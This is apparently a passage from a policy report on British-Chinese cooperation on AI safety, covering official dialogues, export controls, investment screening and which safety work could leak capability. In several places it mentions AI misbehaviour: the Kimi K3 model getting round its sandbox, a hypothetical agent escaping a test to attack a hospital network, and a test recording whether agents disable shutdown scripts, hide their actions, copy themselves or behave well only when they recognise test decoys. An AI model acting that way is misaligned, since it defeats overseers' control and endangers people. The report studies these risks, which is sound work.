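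Shaoshan Liu, a director at the robotics institute whose laboratory she toured in Shenzhen, joined a discussion with her there. In *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first*, Liu (2026) later argued that the two countries could together advance an AI age of "safety, inclusion and prosperity". This is friendlier than the official summaries, but an institute director can't commit the Chinese government to anything.

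### Is there a standing dialogue on AI risk?

The two governments have held at least one meeting devoted to AI, in Beijing on 20 May 2025. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the fullest list of those present. Sun Xiaobo, head of the ministry's arms control department, chaired the meeting with Chris Jones, head of the British Foreign Office's international science and technology department. Sun brought officials from the economic planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The British side included officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which AISI belongs.

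The choice of an arms control official as chair suggests that the Chinese foreign ministry sees AI at least partly as a security problem. But many of the other participants worked for bodies that mainly promote industry, so the meeting covered AI in general, not only its risks. *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development*, a CGTN report (Sun, 2025), says the two sides agreed to pursue practical cooperation on the "healthy and safe development" of AI. That phrase is broad enough to cover either a joint safety exercise on runaway agents or a trade fair.

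Jones had been building these contacts for some months. In January 2025 he led a British delegation to a lunch with Chinese researchers and officials at Tsinghua University, where they discussed safety, ethics and how to balance innovation with regulation (I-AIIG, *UK-China Lunch Meeting on AI Governance at Tsinghua University's I-AIIG*, 2025). On the day of the May dialogue, his delegation also visited the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that runs forums and training (China Daily, 2025).

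The dialogue may well have met a second time, but the evidence is thin. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarises an official statement about a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first and with the same two chairs. The matching date and chairs suggest that this may be the 2025 statement with the wrong year. However, MLex says the meeting was on a Wednesday, and 20 May was a Wednesday in 2026 but not in 2025. Cooper arrived in Beijing less than two weeks after the reported meeting, and neither government's account of her visit mentions a recent AI dialogue, though it would have been an obvious topic.

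One confirmed meeting does not amount to a standing AI dialogue between Britain and China. Their economic talks are much better established. When Starmer met Li Qiang in January 2026, the UK government's *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026) named two bodies, the Economic and Financial Dialogue and the Joint Economic and Trade Commission. Even the first of these had recently gone more than five years without meeting, so giving the AI dialogue a name and two chairs would not guarantee that it continues.

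### Cyber incidents, scientific reports and unofficial meetings

Britain and China might also exchange warnings about AI through a separate forum on cyber security. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that the two governments were exploring such a forum, where senior officials could discuss incidents directly and in private. The report relied on anonymous sources and the British government declined to comment, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and China reach out across cyber no-man's land*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not expect the forum to stop Chinese hacking, though they thought it might make the threat easier to manage. Michael Bell, who runs a security company, told Computer Weekly that without such a channel one side could mistake the other's response to an incident for aggression.

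AI agents make that danger worse. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in Hangzhou and breaks into a British hospital network. For the first few hours the attack could look like the work of Chinese intelligence, and London would want to know quickly whether anyone in Beijing had ordered it. A phone line between officials who already know each other would help, without teaching either side how to build a better model. But it would help only if Beijing knew about the escape and was willing to admit it.

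The reported talks about a forum are also some evidence that contact can survive hostile measures. The month before, Britain had sanctioned two Chinese companies for cyber attacks on more than 80 targets, including British public-sector systems. But Bell pointed out that a similar American arrangement with China in 2015 had worked only for a while.

Scientists have a more public channel in the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Sunak's proposal for an expert panel. The countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to support it, and Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's "State of the Science" statement (2023). Yi Zeng, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable, joined its international advisory panel. The report gives British and Chinese experts an agreed description of the evidence, but it draws largely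 on published research, so it is poorly suited to urgent or secret information.

Unofficial meetings fill some of the gap. Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began at Ditchley Park in Oxfordshire. Singer took his three proposals from one of the dialogues' statements. In December 2025 a delegation from the UK National Committee on China discussed the risks of frontier models at Tsinghua University, according to *UK National Committee on China Delegation Visits I-AIIG* (2025), by the university's I-AIIG. Participants in such meetings can explore ideas that officials can't yet endorse, but their governments are free to ignore whatever they agree.

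### What Britain shares with its allies

Britain's closest partners have direct access to its testing work. AISI and its American counterpart have jointly tested models before release, so both teams see the results before the public does and can compare their methods.

The international network of AI institutes brings government testers together to compare methods and run joint exercises. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not among them, but Kenya's membership shows that a country doesn't need to be a close military ally of Britain or belong to an intelligence alliance to take part in technical work.

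Canada's arrangement with Britain goes further. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, the two governments will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work on compatible security standards for AI.

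Parts of the partnership with Canada are still only plans. The text commits the two sides only to "exploring" staff exchanges, and the partnership renews one from 2024, so officials evidently thought the earlier version needed strengthening. But the text does specify what kind of information the two sides will share and which channel they will use for the most sensitive material. The nearest equivalent in the public record of Britain's talks with China is a promise of practical cooperation.

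The resulting arrangement has roughly four tiers.

| Who receives it | What Britain shares | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including China | Summit declarations, AISI's published results, the International AI Safety Report | Public |
| The Chinese government | Views on AI risk and governance, and possibly warnings about cyber incidents | One confirmed AI dialogue; anonymous sources report talks about a cyber forum |
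| The network of AI institutes | Testing methods and joint exercises | Running since November 2024; China was not a founding member |
| Close allies | Sensitive reports, coordinated tests and possibly staff | Joint tests with the United States; partnership with Canada renewed in October 2026 |

China probably learns more about AI safety from Britain's published research than from contacts between the two governments. AISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and it did not need Beijing's help to study the models because their parameters were already public. Sunak promised to make the institute's work available to the world, and this has done more to inform Chinese developers than any ministerial visit is known to have done.

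Some questions about a model's behaviour are hard to settle through publications alone. After Kimi K3 got around its sandbox, a working technical channel would have let Moonshot's engineers ask AISI's testers exactly what the model did and try to reproduce it. AISI could also have asked whether Moonshot had seen the same behaviour in its own tests.

### What the contact has achieved

Britain's engagement with China has been most successful at producing statements. China signed the Bletchley declaration and backed the scientific report, and its officials agreed in 2025 to work on safe development. These statements have some value because a British official can now remind a Chinese counterpart that their governments agreed the risks were real, a conversation that would have been much harder to start in 2022.

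The evidence for exchanges of information is weaker. Officials and experts explained their policies to each other at Bletchley, Tsinghua and the Beijing dialogue, but there is no public sign that either government has given the other an unpublished test result or a warning about a particular model. They may have done so in private, and a discreet warning that worked would leave little trace. But the British government has been criticised for talking to Beijing and would have had reason to cite an example, so the absence of one is some evidence that no such exchange took place.

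No known change in Chinese behaviour can be confidently credited to the British channels. China has published safety frameworks and begun work on a standard for agents since Bletchley, but its regulators had domestic reasons to do both and could read foreign research without official contact with Britain. The closest case is Zhipu, a Chinese developer that signed commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted. But Zhipu is only one company, and signing commitments is easier than delaying a model that fails its tests. There is also little sign that Britain has changed its own practice because of something it heard from China.

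Three years of contact are therefore only a weak test of whether Britain can separate cooperation on AI safety from competition on AI technology. Talks have continued through sanctions, chip controls and a change of government, so the restrictions don't make conversation impossible. But Britain has kept its more valuable safety work among allies, so it doesn't yet know how sharing some of that work with Beijing would affect either policy.

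## How British restrictions touch AI safety work

A British university must comply with three sets of rules before it can share safety work with a Chinese laboratory. Export controls limit what it may send abroad. Investment screening lets ministers stop a buyer from gaining control of British companies or technology. Research-security rules limit which foreign nationals may work on sensitive subjects in Britain. How all three apply depends on the technology, who would receive it and what they might do with it, and none exempts a project because it is meant to make AI safer.

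### When safety work needs an export licence

British export controls cover software and technology as well as physical goods. Technology here means the information somebody needs to develop, make or use a controlled item. A researcher can export it by emailing it to a colleague abroad or giving them access to a cloud folder. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), part of the Department for Business and Trade, assesses licence applications against published criteria, which include the risk to British national security and the risk that the recipient will divert the item to someone else.

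A university may need a licence to export an item on the government's list of military and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). According to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*, it may also need one for an unlisted item if it knows or suspects, or the government has told it, that the recipient wants the item for weapons of mass destruction. A similar control on military use has covered China since 2022. It applies when the government tells an exporter that an unlisted item may be meant for Chinese military, police or security bodies.

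Most AI safety tests are probably not on Britain's export control list. The list describes items by technical specification, and in 2025 it had no general entry for language models or tests of them. But it did cover software specially designed to control or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. Researchers may therefore need to take more care with tests of whether a model can hack than with tests of whether it lies.

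| What a British researcher shares with a Chinese laboratory | Probably no licence | Possibly a licence |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation tool | A program that records whether an agent obeys a shutdown order | A kit that includes software specially designed to break into networks |
| A set of dangerous prompts | The questions alone | The questions plus unpublished expert answers about making a listed pathogen |
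| A conversation | Opinions about risk, or an explanation of a published method | Unpublished details of controlled technology, given on a call to China |

The table applies general rules to invented examples, and ECJU might classify a particular tool differently depending on its details. For example, a prompt asking how to grow a pathogen reveals very little, but testers also need a marking scheme, and a good one may contain the instructions the controls are meant to keep from spreading.

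American law can treat telling a foreigner about controlled technology as an export even if both people are in the United States. Britain has no such rule, so nationality doesn't affect whether sharing technology within the country is an export. However, a British expert who gives advice or training abroad, which officials call technical assistance, may need a licence if they know it could help a programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

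### The two exemptions researchers rely on

Controlled information can usually leave the country freely if it is already in the public domain, meaning that anyone can get it and pass it on. This exemption depends on how available the information is, not how dangerous it is. Imperial College London tells its researchers that material is not in the public domain if people have to register for it or if only certain people can access it.

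AI safety researchers often put dangerous prompts behind a registration form to limit who can get them. If the dataset contains controlled information, this precaution removes the exemption. The researchers can't simply post everything online instead, because Imperial College London warns that publishing controlled material to get around the rules may be a crime.

The same difficulty applies to unpublished papers. Until a paper is published, its author needs a licence to send it to a reviewer abroad if it contains controlled technology. The government added this to its guidance in August 2024, according to WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls. Few papers on AI safety are likely to contain controlled technology, but authors have to check before sending a draft abroad.

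The other exemption is for basic scientific research. The Export Control Order 2008 defines this as work done "principally" to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily for a practical purpose. Under the UK government's stricter guidance, the research must be done "solely" to add to human knowledge, have no specific short-term practical aim and not address a specific technical problem.

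The difference between "principally" and "solely" could decide many cases in AI safety. A mathematical study of why agents might seek power could meet either standard. A study of how models come to deceive their users might meet the "principally" standard but not the "solely" standard if its authors also hoped to help developers detect the deception. A finished test for developers would probably meet neither, since it exists to solve a practical problem.

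The UK government suggests using a project's technology readiness level as a rough guide. The scale runs from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system in everyday use, and projects at levels 1 to 3 are more likely to qualify. But the University of Manchester's *What can be exempt from export controls?* told staff that the government no longer found this interpretation satisfactory, and that universities were discussing both exemptions with it. That notice is at least two years old, and the official guidance still includes the readiness levels, so a cautious university could reasonably be unsure how much to rely on them.

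Neither exemption is a complete defence. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* states that controls on weapons of mass destruction take priority over both. HEECA (2022), the universities' export-control association, adds that the exemptions also don't apply where there are concerns about the user or the destination. Under the Order, however, several of the restrictions on transfers don't apply to public-domain material. The universities may therefore be advising more caution than the law requires, which is understandable given that a breach can carry up to ten years in prison.

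### Investment screening and university licences

Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can call in an acquisition for a full assessment if they reasonably suspect that it may create a risk to national security, a term the Act doesn't define. To block the deal or set conditions, they must conclude that the risk probably exists and that their response is necessary and proportionate. According to White & Case's *UK FDI*, the decision belongs to the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, who has been Louise Haigh since July 2026.

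Anyone buying more than 25% of a company that carries out certain activities in 17 sensitive areas must notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval is legally void, according to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*. AI is one of the 17 areas, but the rules written in 2021 cover only AI research or products for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

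Ministers have been rewriting that definition, and a draft in the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025) expressly covered companies that test AI systems for safety or security. The draft defined safety to include harm from unintended behaviour or failures. The acquisition of a small firm that checked whether AI agents resisted being shut down would have been notifiable even if the firm had never built a model.

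Businesses complained that the draft was too broad, and some wanted the testing provision to cover only sensitive work, such as safety and security tests of frontier models. In March 2026 ministers agreed to exclude routine uses and tests of AI. The UK government promised in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) to focus on testing directly connected to national security, but did not say which tests that meant. Ministers had not put the new rules before Parliament by early September 2026, so the 2021 definition still applied.

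A test for loss of control seems more likely to stay within the new definition than a test of a shopping assistant's politeness. The government does not want foreign buyers to acquire the ability to test frontier AI unnoticed, even while Burnham offers AISI's expertise to other countries. These positions are compatible because sharing a test result does not require selling the company that produced it.

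The Act also covers assets, including intellectual property such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. A person can gain control of an asset just by acquiring the right to use it, for example through a licence. Nobody has to notify the government of such a licence in advance, but ministers can call it in for review for up to five years afterwards.

In the best-known case, Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, blocked the University of Manchester in July 2022 from licensing its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. The licence would have let the company develop, make and sell products using the technology. An ordinary digital camera sends whole images to a separate computer, but these sensors do much of the processing within each pixel. That makes them fast and energy-efficient, which is useful in both robots and military drones.

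Kwarteng blocked the deal on the grounds that the technology had civilian and military uses and could help build capabilities that might threaten British security. He did not say in his published notice that the Beijing company had military customers. The deal was the first that ministers had blocked under the Act, and it did not involve the sale of a British company.

The order blocked the transfer of a right to use the Manchester researchers' vision sensor technology commercially, but the papers they had already published about it remained available in Beijing. The Act has no general exemption for basic research, so a university can comply with the export rules and still have its deal blocked. Ministers would have much less reason to object to a safety test that two laboratories release free of charge than to the transfer of rights to a product such as a vision sensor.

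Chinese-linked deals still appear to get unusual attention. Between April 2025 and March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications and called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. Buyers linked to China accounted for 2% of notifications but 30% of call-ins, according to Mondaq's *Insights From The Latest UK National Security And Investment Act Report*. That is roughly 26 notifications and about 18 call-ins.

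Some of those 18 may be among the six that nobody notified. But even if all six were Chinese-linked, ministers would have called in around 12 of the 26 notified Chinese-linked deals, or about 46%, compared with 4.4% of all the notifications they reviewed. The Chinese deals may have involved more sensitive technology, so the difference doesn't prove unfair treatment.

Ministers issued only nine final orders, which are binding decisions that block a deal or attach conditions to it. Eight attached conditions and one blocked a deal. About a third involved buyers linked to China, according to Mondaq. Four sets of parties withdrew after ministers called in their deals, and academic research was one of the main areas involved. The figures don't show whether any of these cases concerned AI safety, though probably few did.

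### Who may do the research

Britain doesn't treat a conversation in a British laboratory as an export, so it uses the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) to check some of the foreigners who might take part. Officials consider whether the person's work could pass on knowledge that would help build weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional military technology. The Foreign Office runs the scheme, and its Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre issues the certificates.

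The UK government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts some nationalities, including Americans, Japanese, South Koreans and Singaporeans, from needing a certificate to study certain subjects. Chinese students are not exempt. They need a certificate for research in AI, including a doctorate, but not for a taught master's degree.

The scheme has other odd boundaries. It covers researchers only at employers that are also licensed to sponsor foreign students, mostly universities. A Chinese engineer could therefore join an AI company in London without the check that a university post would require. A researcher with a Global Talent visa, which is for people with exceptional records, doesn't need a certificate even for a university job. These exemptions would be large gaps in a scheme meant to keep knowledge of frontier AI from Chinese nationals, but they make more sense in one about weapons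 that has gradually expanded into computing.

An application takes at least 30 working days, and longer in complicated cases. There is no fast track. According to the UK government's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, applicants have to supply:

- their previous studies, jobs and publications;
- two referees;
- the name of whoever is paying for the work;
- the research statement they have agreed with the university.

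A visiting researcher can apply for a visitor visa first but must have the certificate before starting any research. If the content or scope of the project changes, the researcher needs a new certificate. A researcher who is refused a certificate can appeal, but must otherwise wait 90 days before applying again for the same research at the same institution.

Universities also receive non-binding official advice. In the Trusted Research guidance, the government's security advisers ask universities to find out who their partners are, who funds those partners and how they might use the results. The Research Collaboration Advice Team, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, helps universities with difficult cases. It can warn a university about a Chinese laboratory's military connections, but it can't approve or forbid the project.

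UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, says on its *Trusted research and innovation* page that projects it funds in any of the 17 sensitive areas will face enhanced checks. A safety project with British public money may therefore have to meet its funder's requirements as well as the law's.

### One joint project under all three regimes

Suppose that a university in Leeds and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai want to build a test for loss of control. The project is invented, but each of its parts would be normal in an academic collaboration. The original plan has four:

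- a program that tells an agent it is about to be shut down, then records whether it disables the shutdown script, hides what it has done or tries to copy itself;
- a simulated company network with working attack tools, to find out whether the agent could break out;
- a nine-month visit to Leeds by a Chinese researcher from the Shanghai laboratory;
- £500,000 from the laboratory, in return for the exclusive right to use the finished software in Asia.

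ATAS is the first restriction to hold up the project. As a Chinese national doing AI research at a university, the visitor can't begin until she has a certificate, and her application has to name the laboratory as her funder. Officials might accept a study of shutdown more readily than one of breaking into networks. If Leeds left the attack tools out of her research statement and added them later, she would have to apply again.

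Once she has her certificate, her colleagues can show her the code in Leeds without exporting it. Export controls become relevant when staff in Shanghai open the shared folder, or when she flies home with a copy. The shutdown program probably needs no licence. The attack tools might need one, depending on whether they match the list's description of intrusion software. Neither exemption is likely to help, because the code is unpublished and the partners are building a practical tool.

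The university would also need to know more about the laboratory. If it found that one of the laboratory's departments did research for the Chinese military, even the shutdown program might need a licence, because an unlisted safety tool can still cause concern depending on who receives it.

A plain research grant from the laboratory wouldn't normally count as an acquisition, because it doesn't give the laboratory control of anything. An exclusive right to use the software in Asia probably would, and it looks uncomfortably like the Manchester licence. Leeds wouldn't have to notify ministers of such a deal, but it would be wise to, because they could otherwise call it in years after the money had been spent. If the partners instead formed a company and gave the laboratory a 30% share, they might have to notify ministers, especially since testing whether agents can break into networks is close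 to cyber security.

The plan would therefore probably stall over the attack tools and the exclusive licence. A visit by itself could go ahead with some delay, as could the shutdown program.

A redesigned project would replace the attack tools with decoys. For example, the agent might find a password it has been told not to use, or a dummy server it has no permission to enter. If it uses either, the test records an attempt to escape, and nobody has had to supply software that could break into a real network. Leeds would write this version, check that nothing in it was controlled and publish the code before Shanghai began to use it. Each side would then run the test at home on its own models, and the two would exchange summaries of the results.

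The funding would change too. Each partner could pay its own staff, or the laboratory could give a grant in return for the same open licence that everyone else gets. The visitor could still come to Leeds with a certificate that described the narrower project. If the certificate took too long, she could stay in Shanghai and discuss the published code by video, which needs no certificate and probably no licence.

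This version would probably be allowed under all three regimes, but it's a worse test. It can show that an agent will break a rule by trying to use a stolen password, but not whether the agent could survive on a defended network. Publication also lets developers train on the test, deliberately or by accident, so a model might learn to behave well only when it recognises the decoys. The partners could reduce this problem by agreeing a public template and each writing a secret version. But Leeds would then have to trust Shanghai's account of what its secret version contained, and vice versa.

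Whether removing the attack tools was worth that loss depends on how much they would have helped the Chinese laboratory, a technical question that can't be answered using the legal categories.

### Do the rules discourage harmless research?

Researchers who think the rules have a chilling effect can argue that people abandon projects before any official hears about them, so the effect could exist even if ministers rarely block safety projects. A young academic who reads about criminal penalties, a six-week wait and an unsettled definition of basic research may decide to work with a colleague in Toronto instead. A university's legal department may advise against a Chinese partner because the university risks embarrassment over a project that benefits the researcher.

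Ministers also explain little about their decisions. The annual investment report doesn't say which security concerns led to particular call-ins, an omission the Mondaq analysis criticises, so a university can't easily learn from other people's cases. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Spacie thinks it is uncertain which capabilities the new government will decide Britain must control. Safety testing is an obvious candidate, and nobody planning a three-year project now can know which work ministers will restrict.

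But the rules also contain protections. The Export Control Act 2002 stops ministers from using export rules to interfere with ordinary scientific communication unless the interference is necessary. The guidance says the government does not aim to restrict academic collaboration or vet scientific papers. Most AI safety research is published online, where Chinese laboratories can read it without needing permission. According to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), officials cleared 95.6% of the investment notifications they reviewed in 2025–26 without further action.

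That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers all buyers, most of them British or American, and the record for Chinese-linked deals is very different. It also can't include projects that researchers dropped after a discouraging meeting with their university's lawyers. A better measure would be a survey asking safety researchers which Chinese collaborations they had considered, which they had given up, and why. It would have to separate British rules from other deterrents, such as Chinese data laws, American funders and fear of press coverage.

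Without such a survey, the chilling effect is plausible for some kinds of work and hard to believe for others. A theorist publishing a paper has little to fear from any of these regimes. Someone building an unpublished tool with a Chinese partner has much more to fear, even if the tool is harmless, because neither export exemption is likely to apply and ATAS has no public-domain exemption for visitors. Unfortunately, a joint test for loss of control is most useful while it is unpublished, before models can learn it.

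ECJU could easily reduce some of this uncertainty. It already publishes case studies for academics, and it could add half a dozen about AI evaluations, including a shutdown test, a set of biological prompts and a hacking exercise, and state which would need a licence for China. Universities could then remove the parts of a project that needed a licence and keep the Chinese partner. A case study about a shutdown test would reveal very little to people who want to get around the rules, though officials might object that clear examples help such people.

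## Which safety work could leak capability

The more easily a developer can use safety work to make a model stronger, the more the attack tools in the hypothetical Leeds project would have helped the laboratory in Shanghai.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, includes reinforcement learning from human feedback among its examples of safety work that could leak capability. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that score well. The same method can train a model to refuse to help build a bomb, to repeat Communist Party ideology, or to write better software.

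A developer can also use a safety test to train a model. A test of hacking ability includes a way to score each attempt, so the developer can make the model better at hacking by running the test thousands of times and rewarding each successful break-in.

Leaks through ideas are harder to predict. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, largely to find out whether it is safe enough for its intended use. In a few cases, according to RAND, their discoveries have inspired more efficient ways to build models. The resulting models are no safer, but they are easier to build with limited hardware, which helps Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips. A study meant to make AI more trustworthy can therefore slightly weaken the chip restrictions.

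### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine the dangers of different kinds of safety research. They concentrate on four dangers and don't claim the list is complete.

Joint research could advance the whole field. If British and Chinese researchers found a way to make agents follow long instructions more faithfully, every developer could build more capable agents, which could also do more harm. A government worried about this might decide against the research even if no foreign partner were involved.

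Cooperation could also help China catch up. If AISI explained a training trick to a laboratory in Hangzhou that the best American developers already knew, the frontier would not advance, but the Chinese laboratory would move closer to it. Britain would be giving away a lead that is mostly American.

Some joint projects would expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to the power grid, researchers need to know how engineers defend the grid. A thorough joint study would give that knowledge to the Chinese government, whose hackers already worry British officials.

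A hostile partner might also use the project itself to do harm. It could build secret access (a backdoor) into software that both sides use, or run dangerous experiments on shared computers.

Lost secrets and backdoors can do damage even if no Chinese model improves, so they aren't strictly capability leaks. But a British official deciding whether to approve a project would have to consider them too.

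### How the areas of cooperation compare

Bucknall and colleagues rate how far each risk applies to four areas of technical work. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared software and computing, and evaluations are structured tests of models.

| Area | Advances the whole field | Advances the rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
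|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the least likely to leak capability because people who write a standard mostly record what they all already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have often used standards to favour their own products, and a process that starts with scientists can end with diplomats arguing over wording.

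Cooperating on verification is also unlikely to leak much capability, because a method for confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model doesn't make the model any better. The two sides can also agree in advance what inspectors may look at. The Open Skies Treaty did this by letting countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But inspectors in a data centre might notice how its owners protect it, and a government that helped to design the checks might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the checks in public and paying people to find flaws.

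Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. One partner could use a shared computing cluster for safety experiments and then to train a hacking model, although the other partners might notice. Software for running tests is much less sensitive. AISI's toolkit, Inspect, is already public, and the international network of AI institutes used it in a joint exercise in 2024.

Much of the risk in sharing evaluation work comes from elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model. Testers need it because a model that seems harmless may prove dangerous when given better instructions. Researchers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many kinds of question. Some developers now build that instruction into their products, so a tester who shares a new technique of this kind also shares a way to improve a model.

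Evaluations of biological or hacking ability also draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard closely. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work with much less risk on tests of whether a model makes things up, which don't draw on such knowledge. Risk can therefore vary more within an area than between areas, and someone who looked only at the table might reject a harmless project because it had "evaluation" in its title.

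These ratings are judgements, and nobody measured how far a joint project had advanced a Chinese model. The researchers also don't say how many weeks of progress would count as "moderate". All 22 of them work at Western institutions, and some, including Singer, had already argued for engagement with China. A panel of intelligence officers might have rated the risks higher. The ratings also leave out the benefits of cooperation, so a low-risk project could still be a waste of time. Bucknall and colleagues say that governments shouldn't take the higher ratings as a reason to avoid work on infrastructure and evaluations.

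### RAND's simpler rule

In January 2025, RAND had suggested a simpler approach. It might be safer, RAND said, for Washington to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss how to manage risk instead. Suitable subjects would include incident reporting, which results should count as a red line, and how to run a safety institute. RAND thought Americans might even learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

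RAND and Bucknall and colleagues both favour work on procedures, but they differ on verification. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the best candidates for cooperation, while RAND's approach would exclude it because it is technical. A ban on technical work would be harmful here, because Sacks's complaint about a deal with China was that "we can't verify", and diplomats need engineers to solve that problem.

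In RAND's historical example, the United States also shared technology, giving the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. It is often unclear whether AI researchers can likewise share safety methods without revealing how to make AI more capable.

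American officials later hesitated to share the locks with Pakistan because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND sees a similar danger in AI. If a Chinese ministry trusts its models more, it may give them more important tasks, and a model that is safer than its predecessor can still be too unsafe for a missile battery. RAND concedes that talks about procedures could also have this effect.

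RAND's line has the advantage that diplomats can apply it during a meeting, but it would rule out much of what Britain has to offer through AISI, whose staff are mostly technical.

It also matters which Chinese body Britain works with. China launched its counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, the month after RAND's commentary appeared. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad. When they wrote, it did not seem set up to do much testing of its own.

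A British method would therefore be most useful to laboratories that do run tests, and some of those also work on making AI more capable. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers helped to write the September plan for AI that improves itself, does both. Britain couldn't count on the laboratory's safety team to keep a useful technique from colleagues working on capability.

### Six kinds of safety work Britain could share

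The table applies both analyses to work that British officials or AISI might plausibly discuss with China. It does not cover whether any of this work would need a licence.

| Safety work | What Britain would share | Who could use it, and how | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That an agent has escaped, what it is attacking and whom to call | Hackers could learn which systems are weak | Share, but limit details of flaws nobody has repaired |
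| Risk-management standards | Who must approve a release, and which test results should stop it | Developers could win buyers' trust, or steer the standard to suit their products | Share |
| Testing methods | Software for running tests, or advice on elicitation | Developers could use the advice to improve their models | Share the software; withhold unpublished elicitation |
| Results on dangerous abilities | Scores, or a full record of what a model did | Hackers could copy a working attack; weapons makers could use expert answers | Share the scores; withhold attacks and expert answers |
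| Model-security practice | General standards, or details of particular defences | Companies and spies could use the details to get past the defences | Share the standards; withhold the details |
| Alignment methods | Ways to train a model to do what its developer intends | Developers could build more useful and more obedient models for any purpose | Share what is public; judge the rest case by case |

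Incident notification should be the easiest form of cooperation. The United States proposed such a system to China in September 2026. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said it could include named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. None of these would reveal how to build a model. During a real attack, however, a hospital might need to know which flaw an escaped agent was exploiting, and the same information would be useful to a hacker. Officials would have to weigh the need against the risk quickly, so they should agree beforehand how much a first warning contains.

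Standards are hard to keep from China. AISI should publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Discussing published standards with Chinese officials reveals little that they couldn't already read.

Much of the AI Security Institute's testing practice is public too. In June 2026 it released parts of the software its researchers use for evaluations. In July it warned that low-budget tests can understate how well a model hacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer could take that as advice on getting more out of a model, but the benefit of spending more on computing is already widely known.

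AISI also shares methods with the international network of institutes, which Britain now coordinates, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. If officials in ten jurisdictions know a method, withholding it would probably delay China less than if only AISI knew it.

Researchers can usually publish a numerical result without revealing the method behind it. AISI has disclosed that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safeguards, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this roughly a 40-fold improvement. Chinese developers can learn from this figure that much better safeguards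 are possible, but not how to perform the jailbreak.

A Chinese company's own model is a special case. A record of how Kimi K3 got round its sandbox would help Moonshot correct the model, but it would also reveal something about how AISI runs its tests. Sharing it seems worth the risk if AISI first repairs the sandbox and removes from the record anything that would work as an attack elsewhere.

Two companies or countries can agree on how well a developer should protect a model's parameters without describing their own security measures. Such a standard would not protect Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters are already public, but it could make it harder for criminals to steal a Chinese model that its developer had decided was too dangerous to release.

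Alignment methods are the hardest to classify, because a model that does what its developer intends is both safer and a better product. A method for stopping agents from disabling their shutdown scripts might add little to a model's value, but a general method for making agents reliable over a week-long task could be very valuable to both businesses and armies.

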